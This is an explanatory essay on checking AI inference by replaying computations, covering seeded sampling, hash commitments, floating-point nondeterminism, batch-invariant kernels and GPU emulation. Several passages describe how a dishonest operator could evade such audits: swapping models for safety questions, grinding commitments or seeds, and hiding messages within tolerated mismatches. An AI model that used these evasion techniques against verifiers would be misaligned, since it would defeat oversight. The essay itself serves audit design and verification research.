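# Can alignment be verified by reproducing a model's computation?

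## What replaying a model's computation means, and what it is meant to show

Replaying a computation means running it again to check whether it gives the recorded result. For a large language model, an auditor runs the same model on the same input with the same settings, then compares the output with the recorded one. Researchers have developed replay for customers who pay to use a model on someone else's servers, companies that want to catch faults in their own systems, and governments that may need to check each other's compliance with future AI agreements.

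That last use has brought replay into discussions of alignment. A model is aligned if it reliably acts as its developers and overseers intend, including in untested situations. Replay can help check whether a stated computation ran, but not whether the model is safe, since an operator can report every computation truthfully while running a dangerous model.

### One request, step by step

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. The model consists of its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, often many billions of them, and the program that uses them. Suppose a user types "The largest city in France is". Software splits the text into tokens, and the server runs the model's arithmetic on them, layer by layer. One such run is called a forward pass. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and the final output is a list of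 logits, one score for every token that could come next.

A sampling rule then turns the logits into a choice. Most current serving software uses a rule known as the Gumbel-Max trick, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, set out as part of a method for checking model outputs. The software draws a random number g for each candidate token, multiplies it by a setting called the temperature, T, adds the result to the token's logit ℓ, and picks the token with the highest total:

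chosen token = the i that maximizes ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same numbers from the same seed. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 5.0 and "Lyon" 3.5, and the seed produces 0.2 for Paris and 1.9 for Lyon. At temperature 1, these are added to the logits to give 5.2 and 5.4, and the answer is Lyon because its total is higher. Most other seeds would have given Paris, but anyone who repeats the calculation with the original seed gets Lyon again. At temperature 0, no random numbers are used and the answer is always Paris. A wrong answer is therefore not in itself a sign of tampering, and a replay that reproduces it has succeeded.

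The server adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, and so on until the answer ends. *PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on serving several models efficiently, writes the probability of a whole answer Y to a prompt X, given weights θ, as a product over its tokens:

P(Y | X) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | X, y₍<t₎; θ)

Each factor depends on all the earlier tokens, so one different token near the start can send the rest of the answer somewhere else.

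Engineers divide this work into two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the server processes the whole prompt in parallel, because it already has every token. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The server stores results for the earlier text in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains that decode uses a chip inefficiently because the hardware spends its time fetching weights and cached results from memory and does relatively little arithmetic on them. Operators therefore process many users' requests as a batch in one forward pass, so that the hardware fetches the weights once for the whole batch. Batch size changes from moment to moment with traffic.

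### The claim under test

Replay involves two parties. The prover runs the computation and makes claims about it; the verifier checks those claims and does not trust the prover. For a single request the claim has the form

y = f(W, x, s, c)

where W stands for the weights, x for the input, s for the seed, c for the software settings and y for the output. The verifier evaluates the right-hand side and compares the result with the y on record.

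The verifier can skip the slow decoding step because it already has the finished answer. It feeds in the prompt and answer together as a single prompt and gets the logits for every position in one prefill. It then adds the random numbers generated from the seed to the logits and checks whether the recorded token has the highest total at each position. Karvonen and colleagues put prefill throughput at three to five times that of decode in practice.

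The input x is usually longer than what the user typed, because providers add instructions, tool descriptions and sometimes reasoning that the customer never sees. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving the answers of commercial models, counts all of this as part of the computation. It also lists changes that a customer cannot detect from the visible text alone if they happen only occasionally: a smaller model under heavy load, weights stored with fewer bits, skipped layers, a shortened context, or a cached answer to another user's similar question.

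The settings c include details of the hardware, because chips round their results and different setups round differently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists what a prover must record for a verifier to reproduce the numbers exactly: the chip model, the weights in the number format used, how the work was split across chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each forward pass. The sampling settings are also part of c.

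Someone also has to read the program, f, as well as run it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes a prover whose code secretly switches to a safer model whenever a question touches on safety. A verifier who ran that code as submitted would get matching outputs every time.

The verifier also needs the weights, or at least access to a protected machine that holds them. An ordinary customer of a closed model has neither, so in practice the verifier is the company checking its own servers, a customer of a model whose weights are public, or an inspector with controlled access.

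### Hashes, commitments and the order of events

A prover that could edit its records after learning which ones the verifier wanted to see would pass any inspection. Publishing a hash of each record beforehand prevents this. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and if the function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The widely used SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that starts with 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the string starts with 185f8db3, and the rest is just as different. If the prover later produces an altered record, the verifier can compute its hash and see that it doesn't match the published one.

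A bare hash can leak a short record, though. If the record is either "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one fits. The usual remedy is to attach a long random string, a salt, before hashing. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, a system for auditing a contractor who trains a model on a client's behalf, write the commitment to record B with salt ω as

c = BLAKE3(B ‖ ω)

where BLAKE3 is another hash function, ‖ means "followed by", and c is here the commitment, not the software settings. The prover publishes c at once and reveals B and ω only if the verifier asks for them. Nothing in this makes the record true. A prover can commit to an invented record as easily as to a real one, and Xia and colleagues are explicit that a valid hash alone does not certify that the computation took place. The commitment holds the record still, and replay tests it.

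The order matters because verifiers check only a sample. Suppose a provider has to account for 1,000 answers. If it learns before committing to anything that the verifier will inspect numbers 17, 402 and 880, it can compute those three properly and make up the other 997. If it has to publish all 1,000 commitments before the verifier draws the numbers, any record it makes up might be one the verifier inspects.

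A subtler version of the same trick works when the prover can predict the sample. Some designs save a round of communication by deriving the "random" selection from the prover's own commitments. A dishonest prover can then fabricate a record, check which parts the rule selects, and alter the fabrication slightly until the selection misses the false part. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, tried this attack on their own auditing scheme. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop and did not require rerunning the model. Their remedy is to use an outside random value that arrives only after an independent service has accepted a record for the request. The service accepts only one record per request, because a prover with several on file could wait for the random value and then present one whose false part was not selected. The protocol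 that Xia and colleagues describe takes the outside value from a public service that publishes random numbers on a schedule, using the first number published after the prover has sealed its records.

A prover that can pick the seed after seeing the prompt can try different seeds until the model gives the answer the prover wants, and the replay will still match. *Sable* (2026), a cryptographic proof system for language models, ties the random draws to the request by hashing the seed together with the commitment to the weights, the hash of the input and the sampling policy, so changing any of them changes the draws. This doesn't stop the prover from trying different seeds, so someone else should choose the seed, or the prover should commit to it before seeing the prompt.

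### Five claims that people run together

Talk of "verifying an AI system" can refer to any of these:

1. The prover used these weights.
2. The model received this input.
3. This output resulted.
4. The prover ran nothing else.
5. The model is aligned.

Replay directly addresses the claims about weights, input and output. If the verifier loads the committed weights, applies the committed input, seed and settings, and gets the recorded output, then the record is consistent, and a prover that had used a different model would usually have produced different numbers somewhere. But as Lim and Yong point out, a commitment binds particular weights, not a brand name, so someone still has to establish that the file with this hash is the model the provider advertises. The recorded input and output also have to be the ones that actually passed between user and model, which a user can check against their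 own copy. For a whole data center, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices on the cables that hash everything going in and out, so that an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash.

Replay can also show that a calculation gives a certain result without showing that the calculation actually took place. Baker and colleagues call a declaration faithful if running the declared work gives the declared results, and unique if nobody could feasibly have produced it without doing that work. Replay tests faithfulness, but uniqueness needs a further argument, which can fail. Karvonen and colleagues describe a provider that supplies a short summary of its activations with each answer, as evidence that it ran the right model. The provider could write any text it liked, run that text through the right model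 afterwards, and hand over activations that match perfectly. Checking the tokens against a fixed seed removes most of this freedom, because the text then has to be what the model would have produced with that seed. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens agreed exactly between provider and verifier.

Song's system guarantees only that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, not which chip produced it or when. Song argues that this is enough for a paying customer, because producing the record late takes at least as much work as doing the computation honestly. It is less reassuring to an inspector who wants to know what a particular machine was doing at a particular time.

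Matching replays do not show that nothing else ran, because a second, secret workload could have run on the same chips or in another building. Finding such a workload takes evidence about the machines as a whole, such as their traffic or power use. Baker and colleagues treat the accuracy of declarations, undeclared use of known data centers, and hidden data centers as separate problems. Cankaya and colleagues describe their hashed traffic as raw evidence and leave the search for undeclared computing resources out of scope.

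Replaying a model's computation does not show that the model is aligned, because a misaligned model's computation can be replayed just as well. Baker and colleagues treat testing a model's properties as a separate step, which starts by assuming that the declarations are accurate. Replay can give alignment researchers some assurance that the model they are testing is the one that served the public.

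### Faults and covert adversaries

Some provers are honest but have a bug. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the trouble at first looked like normal variation but came from three separate faults in the serving systems. Karvonen and colleagues report that one of them kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts, and that it went unnoticed for weeks. The fault was in the sampling step, not the weights, and comparison with a trusted implementation can reveal this sort of discrepancy. An operator in this position wants the verifier to succeed, and nobody is trying to hide the fault.

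A prover with something to hide behaves differently. Cryptographers traditionally assumed that an opponent was either semi-honest, following the rules but trying to learn more than it should, or malicious, meaning it may do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) introduced a type in between, the covert adversary, which is willing to break any rule but does not want to be caught. They thought this fairly described many companies, politicians and diplomats. They measure protection against such an adversary by a deterrence factor ε, a number above 0 and at most 1. If a strategy would let the adversary cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties detect the cheating with probability at least ε · p. At ε = 1 they always catch it. At lower values some cheating gets through, and protection depends on the adversary being unwilling to risk getting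 caught.

How large the detection probability ε must be depends on the stakes. A prover that gains G from an undetected violation, loses L if caught, and cares only about the average outcome will cheat when (1 − ε)G is greater than εL. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain to deter cheating. That may be easy to arrange for a cloud company cutting its costs, but it may not be for a state that expects a decisive military advantage. Cankaya has the second case in mind, an agreement between rival nations, when adopting the covert adversary as the opponent to plan for.

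Such a prover can also tailor its cheating to the test. Karvonen and colleagues note that customers can already spot-check providers of open models by sending requests at temperature 0, where no seed is needed. This catches honest mistakes, but a cheating provider could use the full model for requests at temperature 0 and a degraded one for all other requests. It could also exploit the rounding differences between honest runs. Cankaya warns that if the verifier accepts approximate matches, the prover can use that tolerance to hide messages in its outputs, change its software without reporting it, or slip extra requests into a batch.

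## Why two runs of the same model differ, and how to make them match exactly

Two honest runs of the same model on the same input often give slightly different numbers. A verifier who can't account for the differences has to tolerate them, and a dishonest prover can then cheat undetected as long as its numbers stay within that tolerance. The differences come from rounding, and engineers can now trace most of them to a few causes.

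### The order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. A 32-bit floating-point number (FP32) has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 8 apart, so the format has no way to write 100,000,001 and the computer rounds it to 100,000,000. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the steps:

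(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is not associative, so regrouping a sum of three or more numbers can change the result, although swapping the two numbers in a single addition does not.

Language models mostly run in shorter formats, where the effect is larger. A common one, BF16, uses 16 bits and has 8 significant binary digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, rounding discards the 0.0016 and then the 0.0027, and the total stays at 1. In FP32 both orders give the same answer.

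Models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many operations at once, and most of the computation is matrix multiplication. Each number in the result is a sum of products, often thousands of them. A small program called a kernel carries out the multiplication and sets how each sum is divided among the chip's cores. One core could keep a running total, which for 1,024 numbers means 1,023 additions in a row. Or many cores could add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and finish in 10 steps. Both methods use 1,023 additions, but they round different intermediate sums.

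Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that the order of addition has the most influence on the exact bits of a kernel's result. Smaller influences include the precision of the partial sums and whether the chip rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds in one step. The fastest order depends on the size of the matrices, so kernel libraries change the order with the size.

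### From a rounding error to a different answer

A change in the last bits of one activation passes through the later layers and shifts the logits slightly. The most likely token usually stays the same, and changes only when two candidates are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case where the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another run on the same question. Both runs used greedy decoding (temperature 0), which always picks the most likely token, so the two answers diverged at that word.

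A single rounding step in one logit would be enough to cause a swing of several percentage points if the logits were between 16 and 32. BF16 numbers in that range are exactly 0.125 apart, and a probability ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between the two logits.

Once two runs differ by one token, they are continuing different texts. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, first one at a time and then under realistic load, with answers of 512 tokens. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they hardly ever agreed again for more than a few tokens. So if a verifier lets the model write its answer afresh, one harmless token change may lead to a very different text. Feeding in the recorded answer and checking each position separately, as described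 earlier, keeps both runs on the same text.

### The effect of other users' requests

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab disputed the common explanation that runs differ because a GPU's threads finish, and so add their results, in an unpredictable order. They multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same bits every time. They point out that the forward pass of a typical language model contains no step whose result depends on which thread finishes first.

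"Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" identifies batching as the main cause of differences between runs. When traffic changes the batch size, the matrices change shape, and the library may choose another kernel or divide the sums differently. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but users can't control what others send, so the results look random to them.

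In one experiment, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, gave 80 different answers when asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the experiment was repeated with kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

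Cankaya kept the first request in a batch fixed and varied the others. The number of other requests could change the first request's results, but their content never did. A verifier therefore needs to know the batch size but doesn't need to see the other users' requests.

### Differences between machines

Yuan and colleagues tested all 12 combinations of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). With greedy decoding in BF16, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. The length of its answers to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The competition has 30 problems, so each answer changes the score by more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation of the score was about 1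 point, although more than 90% of the answers still diverged at some point.

They also measured how much the probability of the chosen token changed under each condition separately. It tended to change more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on A100s than on L40S chips.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) measured the effects of changing the chip and changing the batch separately, using the A100, L40S and H100. The greedy answer differed between at least two of these chips on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and task, with a median of about 85%. On a single type of chip, changing only the batch altered 6% to 25% of answers.

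Chips of the same type do not differ in this way. Cankaya compared A100s in two different housings, rented from different companies, and found identical results. Two versions of the H100 also matched each other and the newer H200 exactly, because all three do matrix arithmetic the same way. The A40 and L40S each differed from all the others. The differences come from the chip's design, so a verifier doesn't need the prover's own machine.

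More precise arithmetic makes divergence much rarer. In FP32, only 2.2% of answers to the 500 problems diverged, but Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 doubles both memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each to FP32 just before use, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. In the three-chip comparison, it brought divergence well below 1% but did not eliminate it in 5 of 12 cases. This may be good enough for researchers comparing test scores, but a verifier would still see unexplained mismatches, though less often, because FP32 also rounds and near-ties still occur.

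### Atomic additions

Some kernels give different results even when nothing about the run has changed. They use atomic adds, in which many threads add their results to the same place in memory. The hardware guarantees that every result is added, but not in which order. The order depends on which thread is ready first, which varies with temperature, clock speed and delays in fetching data. A verifier therefore can't reproduce the order from a record of the settings.

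Cankaya looked for this behaviour in models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, with weights in BF16 and in several shorter formats. Storing weights with fewer bits, known as quantization, saves memory, but the server has to convert them back during the calculation. Only some models with weights stored as small integers gave irreproducible results. Cankaya traced the fault by running one of them, Qwen3-8B, with two conversion kernels. Repeated runs matched exactly with a kernel called Marlin. When Marlin was switched off, the serving software fell back on an older kernel, exllama, and the results changed from run to run. Exllama's source code contains atomic adds. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large model with 4-bit integer weights, also failed to reproduce, and Cankaya attributes this to its conversion step too.

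Switching to another kernel removes the problem. Atomic adds are more common in training, where the software also runs backwards through the model to work out how each weight should change, but they can be replaced there too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its model family, describes giving each core its own storage space during this backward pass and then adding up the contents in a fixed order.

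### Batch-invariant kernels

If the kernels add numbers in the same order at every batch size, the batch size no longer affects the results. Only three operations in a standard language model involve long sums, and Thinking Machines rewrote all three to do this.

Normalization, which rescales the activations for each token, is the easiest operation to make batch-invariant. The batch-invariant kernel computes each token's sum on one core, even when the batch is small and other cores are idle. An ordinary kernel would split the sum across several cores in that case.

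In matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the result into tiles and gives each tile to one core, which does all the additions for it. For small batches, libraries often switch to a different hardware instruction or to a method called split-K, which divides each sum between cores and combines the parts afterwards. Thinking Machines used one configuration for every size.

Attention, the operation in which each token uses information from earlier tokens, is the hardest to make batch-invariant. During decode, each request has only one new token but may have many earlier ones, so the kernel has to split the sum into pieces to use the whole chip. Ordinary kernels choose the number of pieces according to how many cores are free, while the batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces. With 1,000 earlier tokens, it always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas an ordinary kernel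 might make four of 250 one time and two of 500 another. The server also has to add new entries to the KV cache before the calculation starts, so that the sum is split in the same places whether or not the earlier tokens came from the cache.

Accounts of the cost differ widely because they measure different things. Cankaya cites Thinking Machines for a loss of about 20% of throughput. In the original post, the 20% refers to matrix multiplication alone, compared with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own library. A figure of about 5% also circulates, but it does not appear in the post. For a whole serving task the cost was much higher, and tests by Gond and colleagues also found large losses:

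| Test | Ordinary kernels | Batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines: time for 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens, Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 26 seconds | 55 seconds at first, 42 with a better attention kernel |
| Gond and colleagues: peak speed of one matrix multiplication from Llama-3.1-8B | 527 trillion operations per second | 194 trillion |
| Gond and colleagues: decoding 11 requests together | 931 tokens per second | 415 tokens per second |

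The improved version from Thinking Machines took about 62% longer than the default. The company had put little work into speed, and other engineers soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an overhead of about 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program. Gond and colleagues later measured throughput losses of 24% to 36% for that mode across a range of workloads.

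DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving. It replaced cuBLAS with its own library and dropped split-K in most cases, and reports that its matrix multiplication still matches or beats split-K in most major scenarios. For attention, it wrote one kernel that gives each request's text to a single core, which is efficient while there are enough requests to fill the chip. A second kernel spreads a request over several cores, for the last round of work, when many cores would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek designed the second to add in the same order as the first, so the server can switch between them without changing any bit of the output. It calls the overall overhead minimal, and negligible for decoding. These are DeepSeek's own descriptions of kernels tuned to its models, but they suggest that much of the overhead in the earlier tests came from unoptimized code.

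A kernel whose results don't depend on batch size can still give different results when something else changes, such as how the server splits a long prompt into chunks or whether it reuses cached work from a prompt that begins the same way. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, under such changes. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode produced identical logits in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, every deterministic configuration tested had mismatches in every category. One vLLM configuration matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batch sizes and in none of the 90 between ways of chunking the prompt. Qin and colleagues note that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug, since the developers may not have intended the mode to cover these cases.

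One of their tests compared the logits from prefill and decode on Llama-3.1-8B with vLLM's default settings, and they were identical at only 53 of 384 positions. This matters for replay because the verifier's prefill shortcut processes the finished answer in one pass, while the prover generated it token by token in decode. The shortcut still works for approximate comparison. For an exact match, the verifier must either repeat the additions in the order that decode used or have the prover run software that gives the same bits in prefill and decode.

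Qin and colleagues built a serving engine, Vosti, with that property. It chooses its kernels at start-up and doesn't change them in response to traffic. It reuses cached work only after checking that the earlier tokens are identical. The team also proved by computer that neither scheduling nor caching can alter the logits, assuming the compiler and a few other components work correctly. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti decoded 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and the default mode of either program.

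### Decode, verify and roll back

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, including those that nobody will ever check. The LLM-42 system of Gond and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, lets the server decode with its ordinary fast kernels and corrects the result afterwards. It relies on the fact that a typical kernel, though sensitive to the shape of its input, always adds in the same order for a given shape. For a request that needs a reproducible answer, it works as follows:

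1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other prompts, which makes the first token of the answer reproducible.
2. It decodes the next few dozen tokens in the usual way, in whatever batch the traffic produces, and holds them back from the user.
3. It runs these tokens through the model again, all at once, in a window of fixed size. If there are too few tokens, it adds dummy ones, so the additions always happen in the same order.
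4. It compares the two sets of tokens. If they agree, it releases them all, together with one more token that the second pass has produced. If they disagree somewhere, it keeps the tokens before that point, takes the second pass's choice at that point and throws away the rest.
5. It replaces the stored results in the KV cache with those from the second pass, so that small differences don't carry over into later tokens.

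The second pass always yields at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck. A small window uses the chip inefficiently, but a large one gives the server more to redo after a mismatch. In one test, the server redid about 7% of tokens with windows of 32 tokens and 46% with windows of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check small windows from several requests in one pass.

LLM-42's overhead depends on how many requests need reproducible answers. With one such request among 11, the server produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 when nothing was reproducible and 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode. When every request needed a reproducible answer, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. In the worst of these workloads, it recomputed about 11% of tokens. The prototype briefly stops all other requests during each check, and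 it can't share cached work between requests.

Gond and colleagues intended the method for operators who want repeatable answers, for example in testing. It could also help an outside verifier, because the released tokens depend only on the fixed-size passes. A verifier with the same type of chip and software could repeat those passes without knowing how busy the server was. But the selective version saves money only if the operator knows in advance which requests need to be reproducible. If an audit may pick any request afterwards, every request needs to be reproducible.

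### Recording the conditions

Cankaya leaves the prover's software unchanged and has the prover record whatever affects the rounding. This means the five items listed earlier: the type of chip, the exact weights, the division of the model among chips (separately for prefill and decode), the software versions (including any custom kernels) and the batch size at each forward pass. The experiments used unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, with no special settings for determinism, and most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Repeated runs under fixed conditions matched to the last bit, except for the integer models with atomic adds.

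The first four rarely change while a server is running. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it adds only one whole number per forward pass. If the server mixes prefill and decode in one pass, the record must also include which requests were in which phase and how long each text was. The prover loses essentially no speed, and the verifier does the work of matching the conditions.

Some changes in these conditions don't alter the result. Cankaya spread the layers of one model over one, two and four A100s and got the same bits each time, because passing activations between chips involves no arithmetic. Moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's basic software for its GPUs, didn't change the result on the A100 either. But moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the activations by 1% to 5%, because the newer version used different kernels.

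Another advantage of recording over batch-invariant kernels is that the output depends on the batch size and so provides evidence of it. If a prover secretly adds a request to a batch, the order of addition changes for all the other requests, and an exact replay at the declared batch size may fail to match. With kernels like DeepSeek's, the extra request doesn't change the other outputs, so the replay can't reveal it. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose output is sensitive to whatever the parties want to check.

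Even with ordinary kernels, an extra request in the batch can go undetected because it does not always change the results. In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting prefill once the prompt was longer than about 4,000 tokens, because the library then used a single kernel. In decode, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results, though less often as the text grew longer.

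The verifier also needs the same type of chip as the original run. When Cankaya recorded runs on one type of chip and replayed them on another, the difference between chips hid the effect of batch size. Other changes were still detectable. For example, storing 4-bit weights in a different way produced a mismatch more than 20 times as large as changing the chip did. So a verifier with the wrong chips can catch a crude substitution but not a wrongly declared batch size.

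### Imitating a GPU in software

Cankaya wrote an emulator for verifiers who can't buy the prover's chips or don't trust them. The program runs on ordinary processors and reproduces every rounding step of an NVIDIA GPU.

The emulator starts with the circuits that multiply matrices. On an A100, the basic step adds eight products to a running total. The hardware aligns the products with the largest one, truncates each to 26 bits and adds the results as integers. Other researchers had worked out these rules by feeding test numbers to the chips, and the emulator applies the rules for each type of chip.

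The chips also have special circuits for exponentials, reciprocals and square roots, whose results can differ slightly from the correctly rounded ones. Cankaya ran these circuits on a very large number of inputs, including every possible 32-bit number for the exponential, and stored the results in tables. The emulator looks up these results and needs no GPU while it runs.

The software running on the hardware determines how the partial sums are combined. The source code of NVIDIA's CUTLASS library is public, so Cankaya could copy its order of addition. The code of cuBLAS, which most users run, is closed. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in which kernel cuBLAS uses for a given matrix size, so Cankaya queried the library for each size and recorded the results in a catalogue. The emulator also had to reproduce small compiler optimizations, such as merging a multiplication and an addition so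 that the chip rounds once instead of twice.

Cankaya compared the emulator with real GPUs running Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. For the feed-forward block, the emulator matched CUTLASS on every number on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. Cankaya ran the other two tests only on an A100. For the more complicated attention block, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched for a text of 4,000 tokens. The whole model, with all 36 layers, showed no differences for texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

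The match with cuBLAS is nearly as good. Using the catalogue, the emulator reproduced it on the A100 and L40S at all lengths tested, and on the H100 from 250 tokens upwards. At 100 tokens on the H100, cuBLAS switched to a proprietary kernel that Cankaya had not decoded, and about 38% of the numbers in one step differed. Yang and colleagues have since narrowed this sort of gap by working out cuBLAS's order of addition through experiments from the outside. They then wrote their own matrix multiplication, which matched cuBLAS bit for bit on the H100 and two newer chips, the GB200 and GB300, except where they found a bug in cuBLAS itself.

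Cankaya's emulator covers only dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. Most leading models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many alternative blocks. Such models did reproduce exactly in the repeatability tests on real GPUs, with texts of about 120,000 tokens. Cankaya also read the code of one and found no kind of arithmetic that the emulator lacks, so an extension looks feasible, but nobody has shown that an emulator can match such a model bit for bit. The work also covers only NVIDIA chips and inference, the running of a finished model. Training would require emulating the backward pass as well. Emulation is far slower than running the model on a GPU, so it suits checks on a small sample of requests.

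### The burden of upkeep

Gond and colleagues argue that exact reproducibility is hard to sustain because batch-invariant kernels amount to a second set of kernels, which engineers have to rewrite for each new chip and model design while both are changing quickly. They suggest this may be why operators use deterministic modes mostly for debugging and testing. The failures on Gemma3-4B are consistent with this argument, since the same modes had worked much better on an older and more widely used model. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page is also consistent with it, as it describes the feature as still under active development. When several chips share each layer's work, the feature doesn't yet cover combined results whose size isn't a multiple of 16 bytes, though every model the developers have validated meets this requirement.

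Changes can also come from below the kernels. Yang and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's assembler, which produces the final machine code, may rearrange additions. If a program arrives without finished machine code, the driver on the user's computer produces it at load time, so a routine driver update can change the program's results even when the program itself is the same. An emulator has to reproduce the effects of both the assembler and the driver.

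The burden is lighter if the prover records its conditions, because new software then doesn't have to produce exactly the same results as old software. The prover can update its software at any time, as long as it keeps a copy of every version it has used, including drivers, and the verifier can still get chips of the same type. Companies already archive software for other reasons, and old GPUs stay in service for years.

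Some of the remaining work can also be automated. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that compares two compiled kernels and certifies when they will always give the same bits. It sometimes fails to recognize kernels that agree, but it never certifies a pair that differs. Engineers could use it to try out faster kernels without changing the results.

AI companies have their own reasons to make runs match exactly, even though no treaty requires it. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another uses them to update the weights. If the two round differently, they compute different probabilities for the same tokens, which can make training fail. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the model's reward collapsed partway through a run that didn't correct for this mismatch. When both programs gave identical bits, training went smoothly without a correction. DeepSeek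 also uses reproducible training to track down hardware faults and sudden jumps in the error. Batch-invariant kernels went from a blog post into vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek's own systems in less than a year.

These reasons apply to a company's own chips and current software. They give it no motive to maintain an emulator for a rival's inspectors or to explain an undocumented kernel. The verifier would have to do that work, and start again with each new generation of chips. Until it was done, a verifier without access to the same hardware would have to accept numbers that only roughly agree.

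## Checking a run when the numbers only roughly agree

A verifier that can't reproduce a run exactly has to decide what caused each discrepancy. The provider may have used different chips or batch sizes, which is harmless, or it may have run a cheaper model, stored the weights with fewer bits or changed the rule for picking tokens. Several research groups have built tests that measure how much honest runs differ from one another and flag any run that differs by more.

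### Uneven vendors and faulty servers

Two cases from 2025 show why customers and companies want such tests. In the first, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its large model Kimi K2 so that any vendor could sell access to it. Moonshot AI reports in a benchmark update, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, that quality varied between vendors and customers had no easy way to check it. The company built the benchmark in response, to test tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to run outside programs. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference implementation by coarse statistics on these calls.

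A vendor can run a model badly without cheating. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's own service, which had made 1,286 tool calls in one benchmark run without a formatting error. The engineer's first run, with the published weights and standard vLLM software, was bad enough that they called it broken. Moonshot later widened its tests, and its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists, among others, mathematics problems with long answers, which expose KV-cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. But these tests measure quality, so a vendor could pass them with a different model that performed equally well.

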